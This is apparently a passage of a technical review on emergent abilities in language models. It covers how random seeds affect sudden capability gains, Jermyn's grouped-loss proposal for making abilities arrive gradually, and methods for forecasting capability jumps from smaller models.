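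When MMLU questions made up 5 percent of the mixture, most of the smaller models scored close to 0 percent on the test. At 10 percent, one cluster of runs stayed near 0 and another scored 25 percent or more. Above 20 percent, every run scored about 25 percent or more.

Guessing gives 25 percent on MMLU, so the models near zero were failing to produce a valid answer letter. The split is mainly between models that had relearned the answer format and models that hadn't. Some of the successful runs had also recovered part of the original model's knowledge, but these results don't show that models gain knowledge all at once.

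The runs also split on a continuous score, the loss on MMLU answers. The researchers checked this with Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far a set of results is from the closest distribution with a single peak. For the 10 percent mixture, p was below 0.001, so results from a single-peaked distribution would show a gap this large less than once in a thousand tries. The test was also significant for the grammar task. The language models' training loss had one smooth peak across the 80 seeds, with no sign of the split on MMLU.

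With the 10 percent mixture, all the 1.5-billion-parameter models scored around 25 percent or better. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to size, but they trained the larger models for five passes through the data and the smaller ones for two. Some of the difference may come from the extra training.

Restarting two parts of a model is an imperfect substitute for training a new one. All the restarted models began with the same trained lower layers, whereas full training runs would start every layer from different weights and so could vary more. They could also vary less, because the restarts put all the randomness close to where the model forms its answer and left little time to repair the damage. The experiment is good evidence that chance can determine whether a damaged model relearns an answer format, but much weaker evidence about how a model first acquires knowledge or learns to reason.

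### Complete training runs with different seeds

The Pythia results of Baherwani and colleagues come from complete training runs. Some seeds at the smaller sizes never learned the copying task, which supports the idea that luck matters. But the pass-or-fail criterion would sort runs into two groups even if their final performance varied smoothly. Plotting the final probability of the right token for all ten seeds would show whether the runs formed two clusters.

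Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, analysed all 50 runs in the suite that those models come from. Each seed changed both the initial weights and the composition of the training batches. The researchers found that training was largely stable, except in two runs of the 410-million-parameter model, where the loss spiked and performance dropped. Statistics of the weights distinguished these two runs long before their scores fell, but the researchers needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict final performance reliably.

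Van der Wal and colleagues' finding of stability doesn't rule out the kind of split that Zhao and colleagues describe. They plotted the median and the middle half of the runs, which can leave out two failed runs in ten. They also flagged runs more than two standard deviations from the mean as outliers. But if five runs scored 25 percent and five scored 75, each would be only about one standard deviation from the mean, so this rule would flag none of them. On four of the harder tests, all the models still scored at about chance, so those tests couldn't reveal a split either.

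Runs with similar accuracy often gave different answers to the same questions. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, runs with different seeds settled at about 0.5. If two runs would agree on 25 percent of questions by chance, a score of 0.5 means they agree on about 63 percent.

Average loss hides similar disagreements between training runs on ordinary text. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token probabilities of five Pythia seeds at each model size. While the average loss fell throughout, the predictions first became more alike, until about step 256, as the models learned how common each token is. They then grew apart until about step 2,000, as the models began to use context. After that, the larger models' predictions slowly converged again.

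For rare tokens, the predictions of models trained with different seeds differed more at the end of training than at the start. If skills come in discrete units, many of the less common ones would affect these tokens. But two models' predictions can differ by any amount, so this doesn't show that either model learned or missed a whole skill.

Average loss usually differs very little between training runs. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) gives a standard deviation of about 0.008 between runs of a 300-million-parameter model. Occasionally a run goes badly enough to raise its average loss noticeably. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), five of eight seeds of a small language model reached perplexities between 19.0 and 19.7, while the other three finished at 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5.

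### What repeated runs of larger models show

For *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024), Madaan, Singh and colleagues trained ten models with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 architecture, changing only the initial weights. The standard deviation of their scores was below 1 point on every benchmark except COPA and HumanEval, which have only 100 and 164 questions. Most of these figures suggest that results don't vary widely at larger scales, although Zhao and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that they can.

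The ten runs ended too early to test whether a jump depends on the seed. After 210 billion training tokens, the models averaged 26 percent on MMLU, about what guessing would give. They scored 37 percent when the researchers compared the probabilities of the full answers instead of the answer letters, so they had learned some of the material but couldn't yet answer by letter. The team trained a 13-billion-parameter model for longer, and its performance with answer letters jumped at about 800 billion tokens, under both accuracy and a continuous score. That was a single run, so another seed might have jumped much earlier or later.

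Training runs with similar scores on a broad test can also differ widely on narrow skills. Suppose 1 percent of the questions require a particular skill, and models answer 90 percent of those questions correctly if they have learned it and none if they haven't. If half of the runs learn the skill, this difference alone would give the overall test score a standard deviation of only 0.45 percentage points.

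Later studies differ in how much variation they found between seeds. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in benchmark accuracy among eight seeds of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, even when all of them saw the data in the same order. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale*, three seeds of a 3-billion-parameter model differed by only 0.5 points on average. Yet the effect of the training method on grammar scores ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points across those seeds, so a single run could have made the method look slightly harmful or slightly helpful.

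Some skills seem to appear at about the same point in every training run. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found that the point at which induction heads formed varied little among three seeds in each of six settings. Three seeds are enough to show that timing is usually consistent, but occasional failures are easy to miss with so few. If one run in five fails, three runs will all succeed about half the time.

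Researchers can estimate the spread between seeds with less compute by measuring how much a benchmark score fluctuates over the last checkpoints of one run. *Signal and Noise* (2025) found that these fluctuations closely track the variation between initial weights (R² = 0.82) and between data orders (R² = 0.86). They can provide a useful error bar, but they can't reveal a split between seeds that learn a skill and seeds that don't. A run that had missed the skill would fluctuate around its low score even if half of the other seeds had learned it.

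### A threshold for one run or for most runs

Schaeffer and colleagues showed that scoring rules can create jumps, but Zhao and colleagues found sharp differences between runs with different seeds that remained under continuous scores. The work on seeds also complicates the claim that an ability appears at a particular size. If the chance of learning the ability rises over a wide range of sizes, the size at which one series of models jumps is partly random. It may be well above the smallest size that can learn the ability, and another series with the same data and settings could jump at a different size.

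In a summary for general readers, Zhao and colleagues write that the switch "isn't really sudden at all". That describes the chance of success across many runs on some of their tasks, but not what happens when someone trains one model at each size. The difference matters because people use individual models, not averages over seeds.

Nobody has published a test of this kind on a frontier model. On most of the tasks studied, larger models learned a given skill more reliably, so luck should matter little for skills that much smaller models already learn most of the time. Luck could still determine whether a frontier model learns a harder skill that has only just become possible at its size. Chance may also affect the results of later training. In *Reinforcement Learning for Symbolic Equation Solving* (2026), some runs learned to solve several classes of equation, while others stalled and got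 at least 85 percent of their training successes from the easiest class.

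## Can a loss grouped by capability make abilities arrive gradually?

Developers might be able to prevent sudden jumps in ability by changing the training loss, instead of looking for jumps after training. Adam Jermyn (2022) suggested a grouped loss in the forum post *Grouped Loss may disfavor discontinuous capabilities*. He hoped it would make abilities improve gradually, so that dangerous ones would be easier to notice as they developed.

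Jermyn's idea is to sort the training examples by the capability they exercise, with arithmetic problems in one group, for instance, and reading a data format called JSON in another. Write ℓ_g for the loss on group g. Training then minimises

L = ℓ_1² + ℓ_2² + ℓ_3² + …

Training follows the gradient of L, which is the sum over all groups of 2ℓ_g times the gradient of ℓ_g. A group with a loss of 2.0 therefore gets ten times the weight of a group with a loss of 0.2. Jermyn expected the network to improve in all groups at comparable rates, instead of becoming very good at poetry while it still couldn't multiply.

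Jermyn describes ℓ_g as a sum over the examples in the group, but his formula divides by the number of examples, giving a mean. The difference matters a great deal for rare skills. If a rare group has a mean loss of 2.0 and a group with 100 times as many examples has a mean loss of 0.2, the rare group's ℓ_g is ten times the other group's when computed as a mean, but only a tenth of it when computed as a sum.

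| Training loss | Weight of the rare group compared with the common one |
|---|---|
| Ordinary mean over all examples | 1 to 100 |
| Squared group sums | 1 to 1,000 |
| Squared group means | 10 to 1 |

Squaring the sums would make the rare skill count even less than in ordinary training, so only the version that uses means does what Jermyn wanted.

Even with means, the worst group doesn't always dominate. Twenty groups with losses of 0.2 have twice the combined weight of one group with a loss of 2.0. A high loss can also mean the text is unpredictable. No model can predict the digits of a random serial number, so a group of such text would keep a large weight however good the model became. Subtracting the lowest achievable loss from each group's loss before squaring would solve this, but developers would have to estimate that lowest loss.

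Jermyn also hoped that performance on one task would indicate performance on the others, so developers could test fewer tasks. The same problem affects this hope, because two groups with equal losses can be at very different distances from their floors.

### Letting gradients choose the groups

If people define the groups by hand, they have to foresee the abilities they are worried about. Jermyn therefore proposed forming the groups automatically. The procedure samples examples from the training data, calculates the gradient of the loss for each, and clusters examples with similar gradients. The network then trains on the grouped loss, using these clusters as the groups. Jermyn reasoned that examples whose losses respond to the same changes in the weights probably depend on the same mechanisms. Quanta Discovery from Gradients later applied this idea to a model that had already been trained.

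The groups would shift as the network learned. Jermyn didn't think this was a problem, because every version of the loss is lowest when the loss on every example is zero. But language models never reach zero loss on ordinary text, and a model of limited size has to trade one group off against another, so the choice of groups would affect what it learned.

The clustering might also identify the group only after the jump had begun. Before a network has built the mechanism for a new ability, the examples that will depend on it may have little in common, or may look like examples of something simpler.

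Jermyn also knew of no principled way to choose the number of groups. Using too many would make each group cover an extremely narrow task, but if there were too few, narrow abilities could still improve suddenly while the broad groups containing them improved gradually.

To avoid choosing a number, he sketched a version based on the singular value decomposition. This takes a table with one gradient per row and finds a set of perpendicular directions in the space of the network's weights. Each direction i has a singular value σ_i, which is large if many of the gradients have a large component along it. Jermyn suspected, without much confidence, that the directions with the largest values correspond to distinct capabilities. An example x belongs to every direction to some degree, written a_i(x), which is the component of its gradient along direction i after scaling the gradient to length 1.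 The loss is

L = sum over i of (σ_i · sum over x of a_i(x)·ℓ(x))²

Jermyn offered this as an illustration and doubted that it was the best choice. As written, it gives more weight to common skills. Suppose 100 examples have the same gradient, one more has a gradient perpendicular to theirs, and all 101 have equal losses and gradients of length 1. Each of the 100 would get 10,000 times the weight of the other example, because the singular value and the inner sum both grow with the number of examples that share a gradient.

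The degrees a_i(x) can also be negative. An example whose gradient opposes those of most other examples could get a negative weight, and training would then raise its loss. Squaring the degrees, and taking a weighted mean for each direction instead of multiplying by σ_i, would avoid both problems.

### Earlier or gentler?

Giving a lagging group more weight should make it improve sooner, but not necessarily gradually. Under the squared loss, a group's weight falls as its loss falls, so the last part of the improvement is slower than it would be under a constant weight.

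The table's figures are rough calculations based on the S-curve that Nam and colleagues derived for learning a single skill. Under ordinary training, the skill's strength R, measured as a share of its target, grows at a rate proportional to R(1 − R). The loss is proportional to (1 − R)², so using a grouped loss in which the skill has its own group multiplies that growth rate by (1 − R)². The table assumes that R starts at 0.0001 and that ordinary training takes 1,000 steps to lower the loss by its first 10 percent.

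| Training loss | Steps until the loss has fallen by 10% | Further steps until it has fallen by 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,000 | 590 |
| Grouped, same starting weight | 1,020 | 1,630 |
| Grouped, ten times the starting weight | 100 | 160 |

With the same starting weight, the drop takes nearly three times as long as in ordinary training, which is the effect Jermyn wanted, but with ten times the weight it takes less than a third as long. A developer who tested the model every 500 steps would see the ordinary drop in progress at least once but could miss the faster one. The faster drop is still longer than the ordinary one relative to the training before it, so it would look gentler on a logarithmic axis.

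A group's share of the weight can also grow while its own loss stays the same. If ten groups all have a loss of 2.0, each has 10 percent of the total weight. If nine of them improve to 0.2, the tenth has 53 percent. The tenth group would then get the most training just as it began to improve.

The calculation leaves out interactions between skills, and it assumes that a smaller weight means smaller steps. Many optimisers used for language models rescale their steps, so a smaller weight would slow learning mainly when other groups still had large losses.

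Experiments that changed how much a network trained on a task also suggest that extra weight mostly affects timing. The forum post *developmental stages in multi problem grokking* varied the ratio of addition to multiplication problems, and the more common type showed faster grokking (the delayed improvement on unseen problems). In Wang and colleagues' arithmetic experiment, extra training also made learning happen earlier without making the drops steeper. Baherwani and colleagues did smooth out a sudden drop, but they did so by guiding the attention heads, which removed the obstacle to learning, whereas a grouped loss would only make the network train harder with the obstacle still in place.

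Changing a group's weight could even create a jump. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) proves, under simplifying assumptions, that text packed with facts becomes worth learning only when its share of the training mixture, or the size of the model, passes a threshold. Below the threshold, adding this text may bring no benefit. A group's weight in the loss has much the same effect as its share of the data. Slowly raising the weight of factual text could therefore push it past the threshold, and the model would start learning facts it had not been learning before.

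### Abilities that the groups miss

Jermyn considered what would happen to an ability that had no group of its own. Suppose one group contains sums in Arabic numerals and another contains translations of number words into numerals, but no group contains sums written in words. He thought it would be strange for the ability to do sums in words to jump while the other two abilities improved smoothly. A commenter disagreed, arguing that the whole point of transfer is that training on one thing improves performance on another.

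Jermyn replied that if the third task consists of doing the first two in turn, its success rate should be roughly the product of theirs. If both parts succeed with probability p, the combined task succeeds with probability p², which never rises more than twice as fast as p. But with ten parts, it could rise up to ten times as fast. His estimate also holds only if a model with both skills can already use one after the other. If it has to learn that separately, the ability to combine them could arrive suddenly after it has learned both skills.

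Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues saw something similar in transformers trained on an artificial language (*A Percolation Model of Emergence*, 2024). Once the transformers had learned the grammar and the rules that depend on context, performance on narrower tasks suddenly began to improve. The researchers explain the delay with a percolation model, which predicts how it changes with the structure of the data. They didn't test a grouped loss, but their result makes it more plausible that an ability outside the groups could jump after the abilities it builds on had improved.

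An ability narrower than its group could also appear suddenly. Suppose a group has 1,000 examples with a mean loss of 1 bit, and ten of them need a particular skill. If the loss on those ten fell suddenly from 5 bits to zero, the group's mean loss would fall to 0.95 bits. The group's weight would fall by only 5 percent, and that reduction would hardly slow the learning of the skill.

Obvious categories can be poor guides to what a network learns together. *Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models* tests several such groupings by estimating, for each pair of groups, whether training on one helps with the other. With Alpaca, a set of instructions sorted by type, 97 percent of these possible links were present, so the groups were hardly distinct. Sampling equally from each type lowered the loss by only 0.007 on average compared with random sampling.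 With legal text sorted by source, only 4 percent of the links were present, so training on one source almost never helped with another. For task categories in the Natural Instructions dataset, the figure was 43 percent.

### The nearest experiments

Jermyn reported no experiments, and no published study appears to have trained a network on his loss and measured how suddenly its abilities arrived. Researchers could run a small test by training networks on tasks with known skills, using the ordinary loss, equally weighted group means and squared group means, with several seeds for each loss. They could leave one skill out of the groups and measure how long each drop in loss lasted, both in steps and relative to the amount of training before it.

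The closest well-tested method is Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), which minimises the loss of the worst group alone. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) used it to stop networks relying on misleading shortcuts. One dataset, Waterbirds, contains photographs of birds placed on backgrounds of land or water. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land, so a network can do well on average by relying on the background. The task in CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, was to identify hair colour, and blond men made up less than 1 percent of the training images. The task in MultiNLI is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and words such as "never" are a misleading sign of contradiction.

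The table gives accuracy on the worst group in new data, in percent.

| Dataset | Ordinary training, full length | Group DRO, full length | Ordinary training, stopped early | Group DRO, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0 | 76.9 | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| CelebA | 41.1 | 41.1 | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | 65.7 | 66.4 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

After full-length training, the networks fitted nearly every training example in every group, which left little loss for the group weights to act on. Group DRO then helped on Waterbirds but hardly at all on the other two datasets. Stopping training early made it much more effective. In the fairest comparison, between the best version of each method, Group DRO gained 26, 47 and 12 points, while average accuracy fell by 1 to 4 points.

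A strong penalty on large weights also made Group DRO work well on the two image datasets, but not on MultiNLI. Later evaluations were mixed, and Group DRO did much worse than ordinary training on several other datasets.

Training loss is less likely to vanish in language models, because their loss on ordinary text stays well above zero. The experiments are therefore reasonable evidence that group weights can greatly improve accuracy on a neglected group. But they don't show whether the improvement is gradual, because Sagawa and colleagues compared accuracy at the end of training. The researchers also knew the shortcuts in advance and defined the groups around them, which developers couldn't do for an ability they hadn't foreseen.

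The Skill-it algorithm is closer to language-model training. It changes the mixture of training data instead of the loss, and updates the share p_i of each skill i as training proceeds:

new p_i ∝ p_i · exp(η · sum over j of A_ij·L_j)

Here L_j is the current loss on skill j, A_ij measures how much training on skill i helps with skill j, and η sets the size of the adjustment. If no skill helps with any other, the rule favours the skills with the highest losses, much as Jermyn's loss does. Otherwise, it can favour an easier skill that helps with several harder ones.

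That difference matters because training more on a lagging skill isn't always the best way to improve it. On LEGO, an artificial reasoning task, a model with 125 million parameters learned the third step of a chain in 36 percent fewer training steps when it was trained equally on the first three steps than when it was trained only on the third. Writing questions in Spanish made up 0.2 percent of Natural Instructions. A model that spent a quarter of its training on this skill, and the rest on writing questions in English and answering questions in both languages, ended with a 4 percent lower loss on the skill than a model trained only on writing Spanish questions.

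When the aim was to learn all five LEGO skills from unbalanced data, methods that did not account for the skills got stuck on four of them. Sampling the skills equally solved this. Skill-it, which adjusts how often it samples each skill based on the losses, mainly made learning faster, and it reached 99.4 percent accuracy. On 23 categories of Natural Instructions, Skill-it had a much smaller advantage over random sampling, with a loss 3.2 percent lower.

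The researchers also trained a 3-billion-parameter model further on RedPajama, a large collection of ordinary text. With the mixture that Skill-it chose, the model did better on a suite of tests after 1 billion tokens than after 3 billion tokens drawn equally from each source. But they kept this mixture fixed, so the experiment doesn't test weights that respond to changing losses. They didn't measure how suddenly the skills arrived in any of these experiments.

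### What reweighting might suppress

The commenter mainly worried that changing the balance of the data could change which abilities a model learns at all. The evidence came from Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*. They trained small transformers on sequences of eight labeled handwritten characters, followed by a ninth character to label. A network could solve most sequences either by remembering the label from earlier training or by finding the same character among the eight examples. Chan and colleagues call the second method in-context learning, and tested it on new characters with randomly assigned labels.

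They then varied how unevenly the 12,800 kinds of character appeared, making the frequency of the kth most common kind proportional to k^(−z). When z was 0, all kinds were equally common, and the networks learned from context but remembered no labels. When z was 1, which is roughly the skew of English words, the networks did both, though they remembered labels only for the common kinds. With a stronger skew, the networks lost the ability to learn from context.

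From this, the commenter concluded that making the groups in internet text equally common might, in the extreme case, produce a model that couldn't learn from examples in its prompt. The results only partly support that. When all characters were equally common, in-context learning was strong but memory disappeared. However, the networks also learned less from context when there were fewer kinds of character, so rebalancing the data into a few large classes could have the effect the commenter feared.

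A grouped loss might not have either effect. In-context learning in these networks also needed characters to recur within a sequence, and changing a passage's weight doesn't change the repetition inside it. Each group in Jermyn's proposal is a whole capability containing many words and facts, so weighting the groups equally wouldn't make those words and facts equally common.

The commenter added that a suppressed ability might return quickly if someone trained the released model further on ordinary data. A developer could then publish a model that seemed unable to do something dangerous, and an outsider could restore the ability with little effort. Jermyn agreed that this would be bad. He concluded that the strategy was brittle and had a good chance of reducing performance too much for competing developers to adopt it.

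Nobody seems to have measured how Jermyn's loss affects performance. The gains from Skill-it suggest that reweighting doesn't always hurt performance. But Skill-it sets its weights to speed up learning, and a loss designed to make an ability arrive more slowly might lose some of that speed.

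## Can smooth curves give warning of sudden gains?

Developers may be able to forecast when an ability will arrive even if they can't make it arrive gradually. Average loss is the easiest thing to forecast, so many methods start with it. They predict a larger model's loss from the losses of smaller ones, then estimate the test score of a model with that loss.

### From compute to loss to score

Write C for training compute, L for average loss and Q for the test score. The forecaster trains a series of small models and fits two curves to their results:

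L = E + k·C^(−α)

Q = b + a / (1 + e^(s·(L − L_0)))

L follows the usual scaling law. Q follows an S-shaped curve that starts at b, the score from guessing. The curve is halfway up when the loss has fallen to L_0, and s sets how steep it is. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, tested this version and another that uses a straight line for Q.

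The curve for Q works only if models with the same loss score about equally well, whatever their size. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), they do, even when their architectures and tokenizers differ, as long as they were trained on the same data. When the training data differ, which model scores better at a given loss can depend on the text used to measure the loss. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama. At the same loss on C4 text, the RedPajama models did better on CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation. When the researchers measured loss on computer code instead, the C4 models did better.

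A hidden jump barely changes the average loss, so the scaling law for L would stay accurate, but the curve for Q would give the wrong forecast. Suppose four small models have losses of 2.6, 2.5, 2.4 and 2.3, and all score 25 percent on a four-option test. The forecaster correctly predicts that a larger model will reach a loss of 2.0. If the ability appears at a loss of 2.2 and the larger model scores 60 percent, a forecast of 25 percent is 35 points too low. The small models' results fit any curve that is flat down to a loss of 2.3, whatever its shape at lower losses.

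Even a forecaster who knew the curve for Q could have trouble if it was steep. If the score rises by 60 points while the loss falls by 0.1, an error of 0.02 in the predicted loss changes the forecast by 12 points.

Some forecasters replace the average loss with the loss on the test's correct answers, as Meta did for its Llama 3 models. This makes a sudden change in loss on the task easier to see, but only if some of the small models have already reached that change.

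### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 contains an early forecasting success. According to Krajewski and colleagues, OpenAI fitted a power law to smaller models and used it to forecast performance on the HumanEval programming problems across a thousandfold increase in compute. OpenAI forecast the mean log pass rate, which is the logarithm of the model's chance of solving each problem, averaged over all the problems. It also noted that performance on individual problems could get worse with scale even when the average improved smoothly.

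Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, class this forecast as a prediction about an ability that had already emerged in the smaller models, so it didn't extend from before a sudden gain to after it. The choice of score almost guarantees this, because the logarithm of zero is undefined and a problem that small models never solve therefore can't be included in the average.

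The average could also hide a jump on a single problem. Suppose the chance of solving one problem out of 100 rises suddenly from 0.1 to 90 percent. The logarithm of that chance rises by 6.8, so the mean over all 100 problems rises by 0.068. A 7 percent relative improvement on every problem, such as from 20 to 21.4 percent, would raise the mean by the same amount.

### How often test scores follow a regular curve

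Lourie and colleagues examined 46 tests from an earlier study that had reported reliable scaling. They counted a test as regular if its score followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. Only 18 tests, or 39 percent, met that standard. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, changed direction, fluctuated too much, showed no trend, or rose in an S-curve that would be hard to extrapolate.

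The researchers judged how well a curve fitted the available results and held none back to test predictions, so the figure of 39 percent isn't a success rate for forecasts. It also doesn't mean that 61 percent of abilities appear suddenly, because only the S-curves resemble jumps.

Some of the irregularity comes from how researchers set up the tests. CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, produced a regular curve in one study and a curve that changed direction in another, which offered fewer answer choices. BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one study because the models studied covered too narrow a range of losses, but a clearer trend appeared in a study with a wider range. Lourie and colleagues accept that better measurement may overcome many of these problems.

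### Forecasts that use the task itself

Three studies tried to measure something closer to the ability itself. Krajewski and colleagues fitted accuracy directly to compute, without using the loss. Patel and colleagues used their proxy metrics, which measure how well a model predicts the tokens of worked solutions. Snell and colleagues gave small models extra training on the task (finetuning) to see whether the ability would show up early.

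| Study | Models | Tests | Extra compute in the forecast | Average error | Did the forecast cross a jump? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krajewski and colleagues | Up to 17 billion parameters | 12 | Up to 6.7 times | 2.0 points | No |
| Patel and colleagues | One run with 7 billion parameters | 10 | About 18 times | 2.4 points | Not tested |
| Snell and colleagues | Fitted on 3 billion parameters, checked on 7 and 13 billion | 4 | 1.9 to 4.3 times | Under 0.1 in loss on every test | Yes |

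The direct method rescales accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 1. If Q is the rescaled accuracy, then

−ln Q = A / C^α

This is the same S-curve that Schaeffer and colleagues derived from a power law in the loss, with compute in place of model size. It can describe a fast rise. If α were 0.5, a model scoring 5 percent on the rescaled measure would reach 31 percent with 6.7 times the compute.

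But forecasters need to see scores begin to rise. Krajewski and colleagues fitted the curve only to runs that scored at least 5 points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy. They also report that forecasts become reliable only above some amount of compute, which differs between tests. Models they trained on C4 alone stayed at chance on mathematics and code, so the method could not predict when those abilities would appear.

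The paper's results suggest that forecasting a score by first predicting the loss is less accurate than forecasting the score directly. The two-step forecasts missed by 4.4 to 4.7 points on average, because errors in the predicted loss carried over into the predicted score. It is uncertain how much better the direct method is, since one table lists its average relative error as 4.7 percent and another as 2.0 percent, compared with more than 6 percent for the two-step forecasts. The largest error in points was 5.6, on the GSM8K mathematics problems.

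These results are consistent with the 39 percent figure because Krajewski and colleagues used 12 popular tests and kept the training recipe fixed, while many of the 46 tests were less regular. Krajewski and colleagues also warn that scores on mixed sets of tasks, such as BIG-bench, may rise in steps or change direction.

Patel and colleagues forecast over a longer range, but within one training run. They fitted curves to the first 80,000 steps of the OLMo-3 model and predicted its scores on ten multiple-choice tests at step 1.4 million. Forecasts from average loss missed by 5.9 points on average and forecasts from compute by 5.5, more than twice the error of forecasts from the proxy metrics. The advantage varied a lot between tests, and the proxy forecast was the most accurate on five of the ten. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible ending to a passage, the proxy forecast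 missed by 0.3 points and the loss forecast by 9.4. On ARC Easy, which has school science questions, the proxy forecast missed by 4.9 points and the loss forecast by 0.1.

A proxy metric might give warning of an ability because a model that can't yet solve a problem may still recognise the right steps. On hard reasoning tests, though, the researchers forecast only the proxy metrics, not accuracy. The metrics also average over up to 1,000 tokens of each solution. If a model suddenly learned the one token on which a 1,000-token solution depends, an equally weighted average would change by only a thousandth as much as the score for that token. Some metrics give more weight to rare or uncertain tokens, which would help only if the decisive token were one of them.

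### Bringing an ability forward by finetuning

Snell and colleagues asked whether models that score no better than chance can be used to predict when later models will begin to improve. They used checkpoints saved during each training run of OpenLLaMA, a series of openly published models. They tested these on MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and CoLA, which involves judging whether sentences are grammatically acceptable. With ordinary prompts, the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints scored at or near chance on all four tests, while the larger models rose above chance before the end of training.

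They described each score as flat until the loss reached a threshold T, then rising in a straight line:

score = B + A·max(T − L, 0)

Finetuned models began to improve at a higher loss, which means earlier in training. More finetuning data moved the threshold further. For D finetuning examples, the researchers fitted

T(D) = k·(log D)^α + c

They then extended this curve down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt, to forecast the loss at which models would start to improve without finetuning. For instance, if 3-billion-parameter models started to improve at a loss of 2.2 when finetuned on 4,000 examples and 2.1 when finetuned on 1,000, the curve would estimate how far below 2.1 the threshold lies for a prompt with five examples.

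On all four tests, the forecast threshold was within 0.1 of the threshold observed in the larger models. The researchers then removed the most advanced checkpoints to see how early the method would have worked. The method gave warning 4.3 times ahead in compute on MMLU, 3.9 times on GSM8K, 2.3 times on CoLA and 1.9 times on CommonsenseQA.

This is the best evidence that someone could have predicted a gain that ordinary scores from small models did not show. Right-or-wrong scoring does not fully explain the gain, because the curves for MMLU and CommonsenseQA still bent when the researchers scored the probability of the right answer.

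The forecast has a fairly wide margin of error, however. In a later example, Snell and colleagues estimate that lowering the loss of Meta's largest LLaMA 2 model by 0.15 would take 325 billion parameters instead of 70 billion. At that rate, an error of 0.1 in the loss corresponds to a factor of nearly three in model size. The conversion would differ for smaller models, and many of the errors were well below 0.1. Still, a forecast could count as successful even if its error were about as large as the advance warning it gave.

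The method predicts when a score will start to rise, but not how steeply. The researchers compared several formulas on the same four tests they used to report the method's accuracy, so it may be less accurate on new tests. One forecast on GSM8K failed, probably because of noise, although forecasts made with less data and with more data succeeded.

They applied the method to APPS, a set of difficult programming problems on which all the LLaMA 2 models scored below 0.2 percent. It predicted that performance would start to rise at about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. Nobody could check this, because Meta released no LLaMA 2 model of that size.

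Finetuning needs examples of the task, so it can't reveal an ability that nobody has thought to test. It may also work less well for an ability that combines many skills, such as carrying out a long project on a computer. Because the forecasts come from one series of models, they can't show how much the threshold would vary between random seeds.

### Do abilities arrive in the same order?

If models always learned skills in the same order, developers could tell which skills were coming next, even without knowing exactly when. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) call this idea the implicit curriculum hypothesis in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* They tested it on models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters.

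They wrote 53 simple tasks, such as copying a word, making a noun plural or translating from French. They also chained simple tasks into 38 composite ones, such as translating a word and then writing it in capitals. For each model, they recorded the first checkpoint at which its accuracy on each task passed 80 percent.

The order was similar across models. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.81 over 45 pairs of models and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. Copying came first, followed by simple changes to words, then translation and other tasks that need knowledge, and finally harder reasoning. (The paper's text counts nine models, but 45 pairs require ten, and its table of correlations lists ten.)

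Two models can have a correlation of 0.81 without learning the tasks in nearly the same order, because the researchers put all the tasks that a model never learned in a shared last place. If two models failed to learn the same half of the tasks and learned the other half in random orders, their rank correlation would still be about 0.86. If they failed on the same quarter, it would be 0.57. Some of the 0.81 could therefore come from models failing on the same tasks, which is useful to know but is little help in predicting which skill a model will learn next.

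The correlation fell to about 0.5 when the researchers defined learning as reaching a fixed fraction of each model's own best score. They suggest this definition is misleading, because a weak model can reach half of its best score while being bad at the task. The shared last place may also have contributed to the drop, since a model can reach half of its best score on a task without ever reaching 80 percent. Reporting the correlation only for tasks that both models learned would help separate the two explanations.

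### Predicting a skill from similar skills

Liu and colleagues also predicted how accuracy on a composite task would change during training without using that task's scores. For each task, they averaged the model's internal activity over prompts it answered correctly. They then predicted accuracy on the composite task from the accuracy curves of tasks with similar internal activity. The predictions explained 68 to 84 percent of the variation in accuracy over training, depending on the model.

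The method predicts a task's accuracy at a given training step from the other tasks' accuracy at that same step, so it doesn't forecast future accuracy. It also needs prompts that the model already answers correctly, so it can't be applied to a skill that no available checkpoint has. The researchers smoothed the accuracy curves before predicting them, which makes sudden changes look more gradual. They also dropped tasks on which accuracy hardly changed.

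The measure of success, R², was a squared correlation, so a prediction with the right shape could score well even if its level was wrong. For the OLMo-2 model with 13 billion parameters, using only simple tasks to make the predictions raised R² from 0.84 to 0.86 but increased the average error from 10 to 24 percentage points.

Skills built from other skills should be the easiest to anticipate, since a developer could watch for their components. In 54 of 76 cases, a composite task appeared no earlier than either of its components. It appeared before one component in 19 cases and before both in three.

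*Coupled Scaling* (Wang, 2026) questions whether these links between tasks explain the shared order. It uses the published accuracy curves of four models to measure how often pairs of models learned two tasks in the same order.

Simple tasks and the composites built from them kept the same order in 91 percent of comparisons, against 78 percent for unrelated simple tasks. This difference may not support the hypothesis, because composite tasks are usually harder and models would tend to learn them later anyway.

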